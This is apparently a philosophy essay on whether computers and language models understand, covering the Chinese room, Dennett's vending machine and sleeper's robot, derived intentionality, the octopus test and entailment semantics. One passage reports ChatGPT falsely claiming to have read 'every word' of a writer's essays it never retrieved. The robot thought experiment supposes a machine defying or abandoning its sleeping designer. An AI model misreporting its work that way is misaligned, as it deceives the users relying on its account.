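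Tim Crane suggested that a man who memorised the program and lived among Chinese speakers would soon work out what the symbols meant. He probably would, but Müller points out in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) that the man already understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it. His success would not show that a program could do the same without these advantages.

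The brain-simulator reply supposes that the program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Its defenders argue that if the copy does not understand the story, neither does she. Searle responded by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation would reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

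Searle's answer about the water pipes is weaker than his original thought experiment. In the room, he could report that he did not understand Chinese, but he cannot report anything on behalf of the pipes, so he must rely on our feeling that pipes do not think. We would probably feel the same about a lump of grey tissue if we did not already know what brains can do.

Zenon Pylyshyn sharpened the difficulty by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, and that she goes on talking as before. If Searle is right about simulation, she might gradually stop meaning anything by her words, though neither she nor anyone else would ever say that something had changed. This outcome involves no contradiction, and Searle could insist that the chips lack something that neurons have. But he would have to accept that a person's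 words can lose their meaning without any change in what she says, and most people will find this harder to believe than that a room full of paper cannot understand Chinese.

### How do we know that other people understand?

Some of Searle's critics argued, much as Turing had, that we should judge computers by their behaviour, as we judge other people. Searle replied briefly that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. If the man in the room can produce all the right behaviour without understanding, then understanding must be more than that behaviour.

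We need some way to decide which things have mental states. Searle thought that we attribute them to dogs and apes because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He agreed that it would be "irresistible" to attribute them to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. That discovery would change our minds only if we already accepted that a program cannot produce understanding, so the example gives his argument no independent support.

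The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem about how understanding could have evolved. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so it would not have favoured understanding if an animal that merely processed information could do everything that an animal with real understanding does. This problem is less serious than it looks. It is not mysterious that we evolved hearts, even though a mechanical pump can do the same work. Likewise, understanding may be how brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if machines can produce it differently.

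### The causal powers of the brain

Searle thought that a machine could obviously think, because humans are machines that think. His own view, biological naturalism, is that brains cause mental states through their physical and chemical properties, much as other organs digest food or produce milk. He allowed that Martians might have the same causal powers in brains made of different material. An artificial device with those powers could also understand, but running a program is not enough to give it them.

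Searle supported his argument by distinguishing simulation from duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything. But a phone app that simulates a pocket calculator really does calculate. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Rain doesn't meet this condition because it has to be made of water. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding meets it, so neither the rainstorm nor the calculator example can settle their dispute.

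Critics have complained ever since that Searle never said which causal powers matter. Pylyshyn accused him of treating intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes. Searle replied in advance that this was an empirical question, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But a chemist can test for sugar, and Searle offered no comparable test for intentionality. (Daniel Dennett goes further and denies that there is any original intentionality for brains to produce.)

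Consciousness might provide a test of Searle's view, since he came to hold that a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that people under anaesthesia lose consciousness when the flow of information between parts of the brain breaks down. If consciousness depended on information flow and not on the chemistry that carries it, Searle's view would be hard to defend. The evidence does not show this, because disrupting the flow of information in a brain also disrupts a great deal of chemistry.

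In the 1990s Searle added that computation is not an intrinsic feature of anything. He claimed that, with enough ingenuity, one could interpret the moving molecules in a wall as running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers and Ned Block answered that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone through different states in a systematic way if someone had typed something else. Searle's claim also creates a problem for his own argument. If "running a program" is only a description that observers apply, then we cannot infer from it which causal powers a machine has or lacks.

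### From rulebooks to trained networks

Searle said that his argument applied to any program a computer could run, not only to Schank's. That includes language models, because a person with enough paper and time could do all of their arithmetic. A network that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs roughly two trillion multiplications and additions, so at one per second the person would take over 60,000 years to produce a single token. Dennett thinks that anything so slow would not count as intelligent. Tim Maudlin replies that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we understand nothing.

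Recent restatements change the argument little. Keshet applies it to language models by replacing the rulebook with "learned statistical rules". *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) acknowledges that the man follows explicit rules while a neural network relies on learned weights and patterns of activation, but still treats both as manipulating symbols without understanding them.

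Schank's programmers wrote down what happens in restaurants and decided what each symbol stood for. The only rules anyone could give the man in the room for running a language model are rules of arithmetic, and none of them is about restaurants. Whatever the model has learned about restaurants is spread across parameters that no programmer chose individually.

"Symbol" is also a less natural word for what the man would be handling. The tokens that enter and leave the model are symbols, but the model calculates with vectors in between. A small change to a vector often has only a small effect on the result, and vectors for related words tend to be close together. Chinese characters, as the man uses them, have no such relations, and he treats even similar-looking ones as different characters.

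The Churchlands and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about Schank's programs but thought that neural networks might escape his argument. Searle responded by replacing the room with a gym full of people who don't understand Chinese and who play the parts of neurons. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, rejects this extension as fallacious, because the fact that none of the people in the gym understands Chinese does not entail that the whole arrangement doesn't.

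Arithmetic on vectors is as formal as anything in Searle's rulebook, so vectors do not refute the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics. But they make the man's ignorance much less relevant. Suppose he works through the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. He will write down the numbers that make up the network's "Texas" feature without knowing that they have anything to do with Texas. If those numbers represent Texas, they do so because of their role in the calculation and how training produced them, not because he can read them. In Schank's program, any meaning would most obviously have come from the programmers. Training is another possible source for a network, but we cannot determine from what happens in the room whether it actually supplies meaning.

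Some recent critics reject the argument outright. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starts from what the rulebook would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list infinitely many answers, so it must contain a general method of multiplication. Choi defines the "intelligence density" of a system *S* as

*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*),

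where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce and *C* is the length of its full description. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, so with logarithms to base 2 its density is about 0.01, and the density of such tables falls as they grow. A multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that a system of this kind *knows* its domain, and concludes that syntax suffices for meaning wherever we can specify which answers are correct.

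Choi is right that the man could not just be looking up prepared answers, but Searle never supposed that he was. Searle had already discussed a computer that correctly adds two and two, and said it would print "4" without any idea that "4" means four. Choi reaches the opposite conclusion by defining meaning as an arrangement of functions that produces correct outputs, and leaves the origin of intentionality to a separate paper. Syntax does suffice for meaning under that definition, but Searle was not using it.

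Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue in *Understanding without Consciousness* that Searle failed to distinguish the ability to work with meanings from the conscious experience of them. They compare meaning to the mathematical idea of a group, which people invented but whose consequences hold whether or not anyone is aware of them. Meanings may well be independent of experience in this way, but it does not follow that a system has grasped them because its outputs respect them, any more than a calculator has grasped arithmetic.

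Surprisingly, they also agree that Searle's original room does not understand Chinese, because its rulebook is too primitive to model how meanings are related, and claim that language models do better. But Searle stipulated answers as good as a native speaker's, which no primitive rulebook could produce. If the rulebook contained a language model's parameters, they would need the systems reply after all, because they would have to say that there was understanding in the room although the man had none.

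### Why the date matters

Searle published the argument in September 1980, when the best story programs could answer a few questions about restaurants. For the sake of argument, he granted his opponents a machine whose answers nobody could tell from a native speaker's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper still dismissed this assumption as science fiction in 2001. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes that Searle's line of criticism is older than the current systems.

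The basic idea is older than Searle's version. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

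Searle devised the Chinese room to object to what researchers claimed about their programs, and he assumed for the sake of argument that the programs would eventually work perfectly. His argument may have faults, but he was not denying machines credit for something they had just done. The charge of exceptionalism, that people change the standard whenever a machine meets it, therefore fails against him. It may still be fair against someone who used to say that computers would never hold a conversation and took up Searle's argument only after they did.

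Better answers from chatbots could not count against Searle's view, so a critic would have to show that brains understand because of their organisation, which a program could share, rather than their chemistry.

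## Dennett's drinks machine and the source of original intentionality

Searle thought that brains have original intentionality and left it to scientists to discover which of the brain's causal powers produce it. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett (1988) argued that there was nothing to discover, because human thoughts get their intentionality from something else, just as maps and road signs do.

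The essay grew out of a 1985 conversation. Dennett had proposed a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Jerry Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett, who had assumed that Fodor was on his side against Searle, decided to take the vending machine seriously.

### The machine in Panama

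Dennett describes a soft-drink machine, built by an American company, with a device for testing coins. He calls it a "two-bitser", from "two bits", American slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We might say that Q means "there is a US quarter here now". Certain worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put the device into Q, and we then say the device has made a mistake.

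Nothing in the mechanism makes this a mistake. The same laws of physics explain why quarters trigger Q and why slugs do. Someone who examined only the device could describe it as a flawless detector of quarters-or-slugs. It counts as a fallible quarter detector only because the people who designed, bought and use it want quarters.

Dennett then imagines shipping the machine to Panama, where the local coin is the quarter-balboa. He had learned from a coin dealer that ordinary vending machines could not distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The machine therefore accepts them, and its device enters the same physical state as before. In its new job, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

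According to Dennett and Ruth Millikan, the point at which accepting balboas stops being an error depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the owner of Panama's Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, it correctly identifies even the first one. If it arrived by accident, its response to the first balboa means nothing, and the state it enters gets its new meaning only when someone puts the machine to use. This holds even if the machine has a counter that still records ten years of American quarters. Some cases will be unclear, such as that of an owner who bought the machine without thinking about coins, and Dennett denies that any deeper fact would settle them.

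Most philosophers would accept all of this about a vending machine, but Dennett thought it was equally true of people. He imagined moving a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses. Only trained biologists can tell the two animals apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he falsely believe that it is a horse, or truly believe that it is a schmorse? Fodor, Searle and Saul Kripke thought there was a fact about what Jones believes that does not depend on how anyone interprets him. Dennett thought there was no more of a fact about Jones's belief than about the state of the vending machine in Panama.

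Unlike the drinks machine, Jones can remember horses, explain what he thinks and admit that he was wrong. Dennett's next example is a machine that can do these things too.

### The sleeper's robot

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years. Your children will be long dead by then, and their descendants may not care about you. If you leave the capsule in one place, someone may decide to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move around.

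The robot must find energy and avoid danger. If other people have the same idea, it must compete with their robots or form alliances with them. You cannot foresee every situation, so you design it to make its own plans, learn from its errors and report on its internal states. Once you fall asleep, you can no longer control it. It may make plans you would have hated, and another robot might talk it into abandoning you.

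According to Fodor's principle, the robot has only derived intentionality, because you built it to serve your purposes. Dennett replied that if the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, ours is too. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes cannot plan, but natural selection has produced animals that plan for themselves, sometimes in ways that do not benefit their genes.

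One can escape this conclusion by granting the robot original intentionality, and Fred Dretske came close to doing so. He told Dennett that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was first made but could acquire it by learning from its environment. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends, a state's meaning becomes fixed and mistakes become possible. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to do the same for states that animals are born with. Neither objection shows that learning is irrelevant, and Dretske's view leaves open whether a trained network could have original intentionality.

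Dennett's argument has less force against Searle, who never claimed that artifacts as such cannot think. Searle can say that the robot lacks original intentionality because it only runs a program, while our brains have the right causal powers. The argument works best against people who exclude machines simply because someone made them. They can apply this criterion consistently, since a robot remains an artifact however clever it becomes, but it seems arbitrary. If a laboratory assembled a human being cell by cell, we would hardly conclude that she could not think about anything in her own right.

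### Purposes without a designer

The robot's designer knew what she wanted, whereas natural selection has no mind. Dennett's response uses what he calls the intentional stance, which is explaining or predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can take this stance and expect it to defend its queen. Dennett thinks we can treat natural selection the same way and say that "Mother Nature" chose hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make.

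Dennett did not think selection involves any actual thoughts. In a later article, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he discusses a nineteenth-century critic's complaint that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts this description and adds that Turing similarly discovered that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

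If our thoughts get their content from natural selection, that content can be no more definite than the reasons selection favoured them. A frog will snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. We can say that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that it correctly signalled a small dark moving thing and some later process went wrong. Where almost all such things are flies, frogs would have eaten equally well with either kind of signal, so Dennett concludes that nothing determines which kind the frog has.

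Dennett says the same about people. A tribe might use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. If a visitor showed them acetylene and they called it glug, they would be mistaken only if "glug" meant methane rather than any gas of that general type. Nothing they have said or done settles which it meant, and Dennett thinks nothing else could.

This is plausible for "glug", but it is harder to accept that what we mean is indefinite in general. Kripke considered someone whose past use of "plus" fits both addition and "quus", a function that gives the same answers as addition for every sum the person has done so far but different answers for some others. He was sympathetic to the reply that each of us knows directly that we mean plus. Dennett rejects this authority over our own meanings. Our certainty is not a good reason to insist on that authority,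 because someone who had meant quus all along would be just as certain and would express it in the same words.

Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to selection or introspection. A cow seen in poor light may cause someone to say "horse", but only because the word is already connected with horses. Horses would cause people to say "horse" even if cows never did. Dennett objected that this does not show that the word means *horse* rather than *horse or something that looks like one*.

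### Being caused and being interpreted

Searle replies to Dennett that natural selection has no purposes. Darwin explained why organisms look designed without supposing that anyone wanted them that way. Saying that Mother Nature "chose" hearts is therefore as-if talk, like saying that a lawn is thirsty. Searle adds that as-if intentionality cannot be the source of the real kind, because treating something as if it had beliefs already requires a mind that can really think about it.

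Dennett anticipated this and argued that selection has one of the marks of real intentionality, which is that it matters how we describe the object of a thought. George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he did not wonder whether Scott was Scott, even though Scott was the author. Dennett found the same feature in enzymes that correct errors in the construction of proteins. The enzyme doesn't recognize them as errors, but it exists *because* they were errors, and describing them merely as molecules of a certain shape would leave out why it exists.

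However, ordinary causal explanations work like this too. A bridge may collapse because a lorry was too heavy, not because it was red, even if it was both. This gives us no reason to attribute thoughts about weight to gravity. Searle is therefore right that selection does not mean anything. But a heart can have the function of pumping blood without anyone having wanted it to, so a theory of content could rely on functions without attributing purposes to evolution.

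A realist about original intentionality can go further than Searle and accept that natural selection helps determine what our thoughts are about. A sign that says "Austin" is about the city only because people use and interpret it that way. Selection helped cause our thoughts, but it does not use or interpret them. Parents might have a child because they want someone to inherit the farm. Their purpose explains why the child exists but does not make her thoughts derivative of theirs.

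I think is unnecessary here to look for a further flaw in Dennett's argument.

It conflates two relations under the word "derived", owing one's existence to a process and owing one's meaning to an interpreter. A map's intentionality counts as derived only because the map owes its meaning to an interpreter.

Dennett can point out that the content of Jones's thoughts may change with his surroundings, as the content of the two-bitser's states does. But that shows only that content depends partly on things outside the head. Externalists accept this without concluding that someone else has to interpret our thoughts.

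But the same reply applies to the robot. By the year 2300 its designer has been asleep for centuries, and nobody is interpreting the robot's internal states. If the absence of an interpreter is enough for original intentionality, the robot may have it too. Anyone who wants to separate us from the robot has to name another difference, and the most popular candidate is consciousness.

### Does derivation stop at consciousness?

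Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that the basic kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience. If you seem to see a red ball on your left, the experience itself presents a ball there, and nobody has to interpret it. On this view, words and unconscious states are about things because of their connections to conscious states. The physicist Roger Penrose makes the related claim that understanding, in normal usage, requires some awareness. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote this claim in order to reject it.

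This view does not reserve original intentionality for humans, since animals are conscious and machines might be. It also explains why we feel that our thoughts have definite meanings, regardless of what natural selection favoured. But experience cannot determine everything our thoughts are about. A schmorse looks to Jones exactly as a horse does, so his experience cannot determine which one he is thinking of. A defender can say that experience supplies some of the content and that Jones's surroundings and history supply the rest. Then consciousness is not sufficient for reference to a particular kind of thing, even if it is necessary.

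Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness alone would not give a language model meaning or understanding either. He imagines someone carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that an Egyptologist could read. The copyist is conscious and is pursuing a goal, but the signs mean nothing to her.

That is correct, but it does not refute the phenomenal view. The copyist is still thinking about the shapes, the pen and the paper, and a defender would say that her experience makes these thoughts possible. The example shows that a conscious being can fail to understand particular signs, but not that it could be conscious without thinking about anything.

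Krzanowski proposes that a system has meaning of its own only if its states can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. It must be committed to what it represents, sensitive to error and responsive to reasons. The two-bitser fails this test because only its owners care about slugs. Krzanowski thinks that language models also fail, since developers train them to predict text and not to represent the truth. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would become just as fluent. But a child who heard only nonsense would presumably learn to talk nonsense, and this tells us little about children who hear ordinary speech. Krzanowski accepts that a sufficiently complex system might in principle develop such commitments, and we cannot tell from the training objective alone whether any current model has done so.

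### Borrowed meaning in people and models

Cappelen and Dever argue that the distinction between original and derived intentionality does not separate us from language models, because much of our thought has derived content. Their example is Alex, who thinks to herself that quarks come in three colours. She can think about quarks only because she has learned a language that has a word for them, and her thought gets its content from the sentence. Her perceptual beliefs do not come from language, but their content also has a source outside her, because evolution selected her perceptual systems to represent certain things.

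The argument about perception has the same weakness as Dennett's. Cappelen and Dever count content as derived if it originates outside the thinker, and evolution meets that condition without interpreting anything. The argument about quarks is better, because Alex's thought depends on how other people use a word and she still has the belief. A state can therefore be a genuine belief even if its content is derived from other people.

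It doesn't follow that a thinker could have *only* borrowed content. Alex borrows the word "quark" from physicists, but if everyone had borrowed all their meanings from someone else, there would have been nothing to borrow. Cappelen and Dever therefore need some other source of content. They think whatever externalist account works for Alex will also work for ChatGPT, but that depends on the details of the account.

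They also consider the suggestion that Alex's thought is original because she could choose to mean something else by "quark". They reply that a model can adopt a new meaning for a word when asked. But a calculator will also store a new value for *x* on request, and nobody thinks it has decided what *x* means. The comparison with Alex works only if the model really chooses, which is part of the dispute.

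Cappelen and Dever's criticism of Searle's definition is more damaging. Searle's list of derived forms runs "sentences, pictures, etc.", and they ask what the "etc." covers. To exclude language models, it has to cover their internal states but not ours, and Searle's definition gives no reason for this difference. If the only reason were a wish to keep machines out, the charge of exceptionalism would be justified. Consciousness and Krzanowski's sensitivity to error are better candidates, because one can state both without mentioning machines, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine has either.

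In a 2025 passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, Emma Borg agrees with the sceptics that language models lack original intentionality, and says that they are neither agents nor conscious. Unlike the sceptics, she says that the models' outputs can still be meaningful. She adds that it may make no sense to say that the models understand or think, at least if thinking requires original intentionality.

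This fits Borg's general view of language, which she explains in an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*. She holds that a sentence has a literal meaning that comes from its words and how they are combined. She uses an example from Charles Travis in which someone who wants milk for tea is told that there is milk in the fridge, but finds only a small puddle on the bottom shelf. In Borg's view, the sentence was literally true, even though it didn't help with the tea.

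Borg can therefore agree with Cappelen and Dever that a chatbot's sentence about Madrid is true, but they disagree about whether the chatbot believes it. Alex's thought about quarks shows that a belief can have borrowed content, so Borg cannot rule out belief just because a model's words get their meaning from us. Her stronger reasons for denying belief are that models are not agents and are not conscious, though Cappelen and Dever dispute the first.

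In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend a similar view of the outputs and point out that calling them meaningful does not praise the machine. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It produced the claim that it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved the essays. The claim was false, so it must have meant something, but it could be false without ChatGPT meaning anything by it.

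The view that models only borrow meaning is harder to apply to a name that no human has used before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that even a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human texts, much as a photocopy does. They then object that a model might introduce a new name for a new thing, and that name would have no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. One solution is to credit the model with beliefs and intentions because they explain its behaviour well, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Another is to say that the name refers to nothing until a reader starts using it, just as the two-bitser became a balboa detector only once someone in Panama put it to use.

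## The octopus that learns only from text

If a model's words mean something only because people interpret them, what would the model need in order to mean something by them itself? The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked this about computers in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his worry that the meaning of a computer's symbols was "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

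### A Chinese–Chinese dictionary

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word she looks up is defined by other words that she must also look up. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes this as a "merry-go-round", because she never gets from the words to the things they stand for. Her task is hardest if Chinese is her first language, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) specifies. Someone who already spoke English would at least know what a dictionary is for and what people usually have words for.

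Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to representations that are not symbols. Some of these would resemble sensory input, and others would record the features that all members of a category share. Not every word needs such a connection, because a child who has seen horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how many words readers must already know to learn the rest from definitions.

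Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve the problem. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text has no sensory input to connect its words to. It does have much more to learn from than a dictionary would provide, since its text includes stories, instructions and arguments. The question is whether any amount of such text would be enough.

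### The tapped cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on text would not learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who exchange text messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and listens for as long as it likes. It becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts B off and starts answering A itself.

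The octopus copes well with small talk. Then A builds a catapult for coconuts, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a catapult, so Bender and Koller expect it to give the kind of vague reply B often gave. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller think the octopus will have nothing useful to say, because it cannot work out how A could use sticks against a bear.

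Bender and Koller use "form" to mean the observable marks of language, such as letters on a screen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises their view of meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents they serve to express. A intends to get advice about a bear, and the bear is not part of the language. The octopus receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning".

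Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller object only to what the octopus learned from. Their objection would not apply if the same octopus had spent a year on the beach, where it could observe the things people were talking about.

### Would it fail, or would it lack meaning anyway?

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two claims in Bender and Koller's argument. If understanding a word means identifying what it refers to in the world, a system with no access to the world lacks understanding in that sense. Bender and Koller also claim that such a system could not even *emulate* understanding, so it would sooner or later fail at some task. Later systems provide evidence about the predicted failure, but not about whether a system that succeeded would still lack meaning.

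Bender and Koller tested their prediction on GPT-2, a model trained only on text. It produced no coherent advice about the bear and could not do simple sums, which they argued were beyond any pure language model. In the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the same prompts to GPT-3, a larger model also trained only on text. It got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

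Michael thinks this misses the point, because the bear was meant to illustrate B's ability to deal with a new situation, and GPT-3 may just have been recalling advice from the National Park Service. That is fair, since the octopus had presumably never overheard a conversation about bears. But this difference also makes the octopus a poor model of GPT-3, whose training text described far more of the world than two people's messages would.

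Michael also takes GPT-3's need for coaxing as a sign that it was not much use in conversation. This matters less now that developers train models to follow instructions. He also points out that GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, not to give correct answers, so a bad answer might not show a lack of ability. Models also learn from what people choose to mention, and people write about black sheep more than their numbers would suggest because ordinary sheep are not worth mentioning. But imitating what people write does not explain every mistake. When Allyson Ettinger asked BERT, a model that fills in blanks, to complete "A robin is not a", its first choice was "robin", which hardly anyone would write.

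The general prediction is almost impossible to refute. Koller agreed that unrestricted communication would "eventually" expose a learner that had seen only form, but the learner could succeed any number of times before that happened. The more definite prediction, about arithmetic, was wrong.

The story of the octopus persuades people largely because they expect that the octopus won't be able to help A. One can still say that GPT-3 attached no meaning to its advice about the bear. But if a text-only system gives good advice, the only reason left to deny that it has learned meaning is the definition of meaning as a relation to something outside language, and many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject that definition.

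### Meaning as conceptual role

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning lies largely in conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links a concept to other concepts. It notes that we understand many expressions that have no referent we could perceive, including words for abstractions ("justice"), for things that don't exist ("aphid-sized accordion") and for things that couldn't exist ("perpetual motion machine"). We can also reason that if San Francisco had a king, which it doesn't, he would live in the Presidio.

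Even a word for an ordinary object may not get its meaning from the examples we have seen. Postage stamps are usually small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might make theirs from pheromones. We would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. According to Piantadosi and Hill, knowing what a stamp is mainly means knowing how it is connected with payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn such connections from text.

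They compare text to the moon's movements to explain why text should contain this information. One can work out a theory of gravity from those movements because gravity produced them, and people's concepts similarly produced the text. This is a good answer to the claim that a learner who sees only one side of a relation can discover nothing about the other.

Some evidence suggests that text-only models recover such connections. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the geometry of colour words in these models resembles that of human colour perception. In another study, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid made of text. The model then used other direction words correctly. It also did so when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they assigned the words to directions at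 random.

These results also illustrate the main difficulty for the conceptual-role view. The relations between north, south, east and west are the same in the rotated grid, so they could not determine which way north is without the examples. Similarly, if the people on Dennett's imaginary planet used the word "horse" for schmorses and wrote about them exactly as we write about horses, a model trained on their text would be identical to one trained on ours. The word would have the same role in both models, but their text would be about schmorses and ours about horses. A word's role therefore does not determine what it refers to without something else, such as perception or the word's history.

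Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, but compare the octopus to people who did not know that water is H₂O and still meant something by "water". However, those people could pick out water by looking at it or drinking it, while the octopus has no way of picking out a coconut.

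Some meaningful words have no referents, but it does not follow that all words could lack them. We understand "king of San Francisco" because we understand "king" and "San Francisco", and people had contact with kings and with the city. Harnad could accept all of Piantadosi and Hill's examples, since he required only that some words be connected directly to the world. Piantadosi and Hill's argument shows that Bender and Koller were wrong to expect nothing resembling meaning from text, but it does not show that a language could work without any reference.

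The conceptual-role view can also count against models, because it makes their meaning depend on having the right internal relations. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that could name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent, could not name the celebrity. The models could easily reverse such a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was in how training had stored the fact rather than in their grasp of the relation. In another study, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them. A person who knows a cipher may also misread an unexpected sentence, but the difference would rarely be so large.

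### What one can prove about text

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what a programming language means from code alone, without seeing a program run. Critics replied that code often contains tests, such as a line asserting that *x* equals 3, and that programmers write tests they expect to pass. In 2021 Merrill and colleagues studied an idealised learner with unlimited access to such hints. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

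If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, these hints are enough. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as "2 + 6", perhaps "8", and uses that string's position as a label. Any other expression with the same value gets the same label, so the learner can always tell whether two expressions are equivalent. It doesn't need to know that the label stands for the number eight.

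The task can become impossible if the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number *n* and a function that returns "true" if *n* is less than *M*. The learner can ask about only finitely many programs. If every answer is "true", the learner can't tell whether *M* is infinite or a finite number larger than every *n* it has tried.

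Merrill and colleagues say that this proves nothing about natural languages, and their standard allows the learner no mistakes. The problem also probably has little to do with text, because someone who ran the same programs and watched the results would be no better off, like Kripke's speaker, whose past sums fit both "plus" and "quus".

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) obtained a more encouraging result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They proved that, under certain assumptions about writers, one can use the probabilities of texts to discover which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

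In the simplest version, writers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. A writer who has just written *x* is then as likely to write *y* next as to repeat *x*, provided that she believes *y*. If *x* entails *y*, this is true of everyone who believes *x*. If it does not, some writers will believe *x* but not *y*, and *y* will follow *x* less often. So *x* entails *y* if and only if

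*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*),

where *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*.

Real writers do not choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief. They are more likely to write a sentence if it tells the reader something new, and less likely to write it if it is long or complicated. The condition is now

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x* end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y* end),

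where "end" means that the text stops. Each side compares the probability of adding *y* with that of stopping. If *x* entails *y*, then adding *y* after *x* is just as pointless as writing *y* twice, and the two ratios are equal.

The theorem is about an ideal model that has learned these probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting alone would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A real model can generalise from similar sentences instead of counting, but the proof does not guarantee that it will do so correctly.

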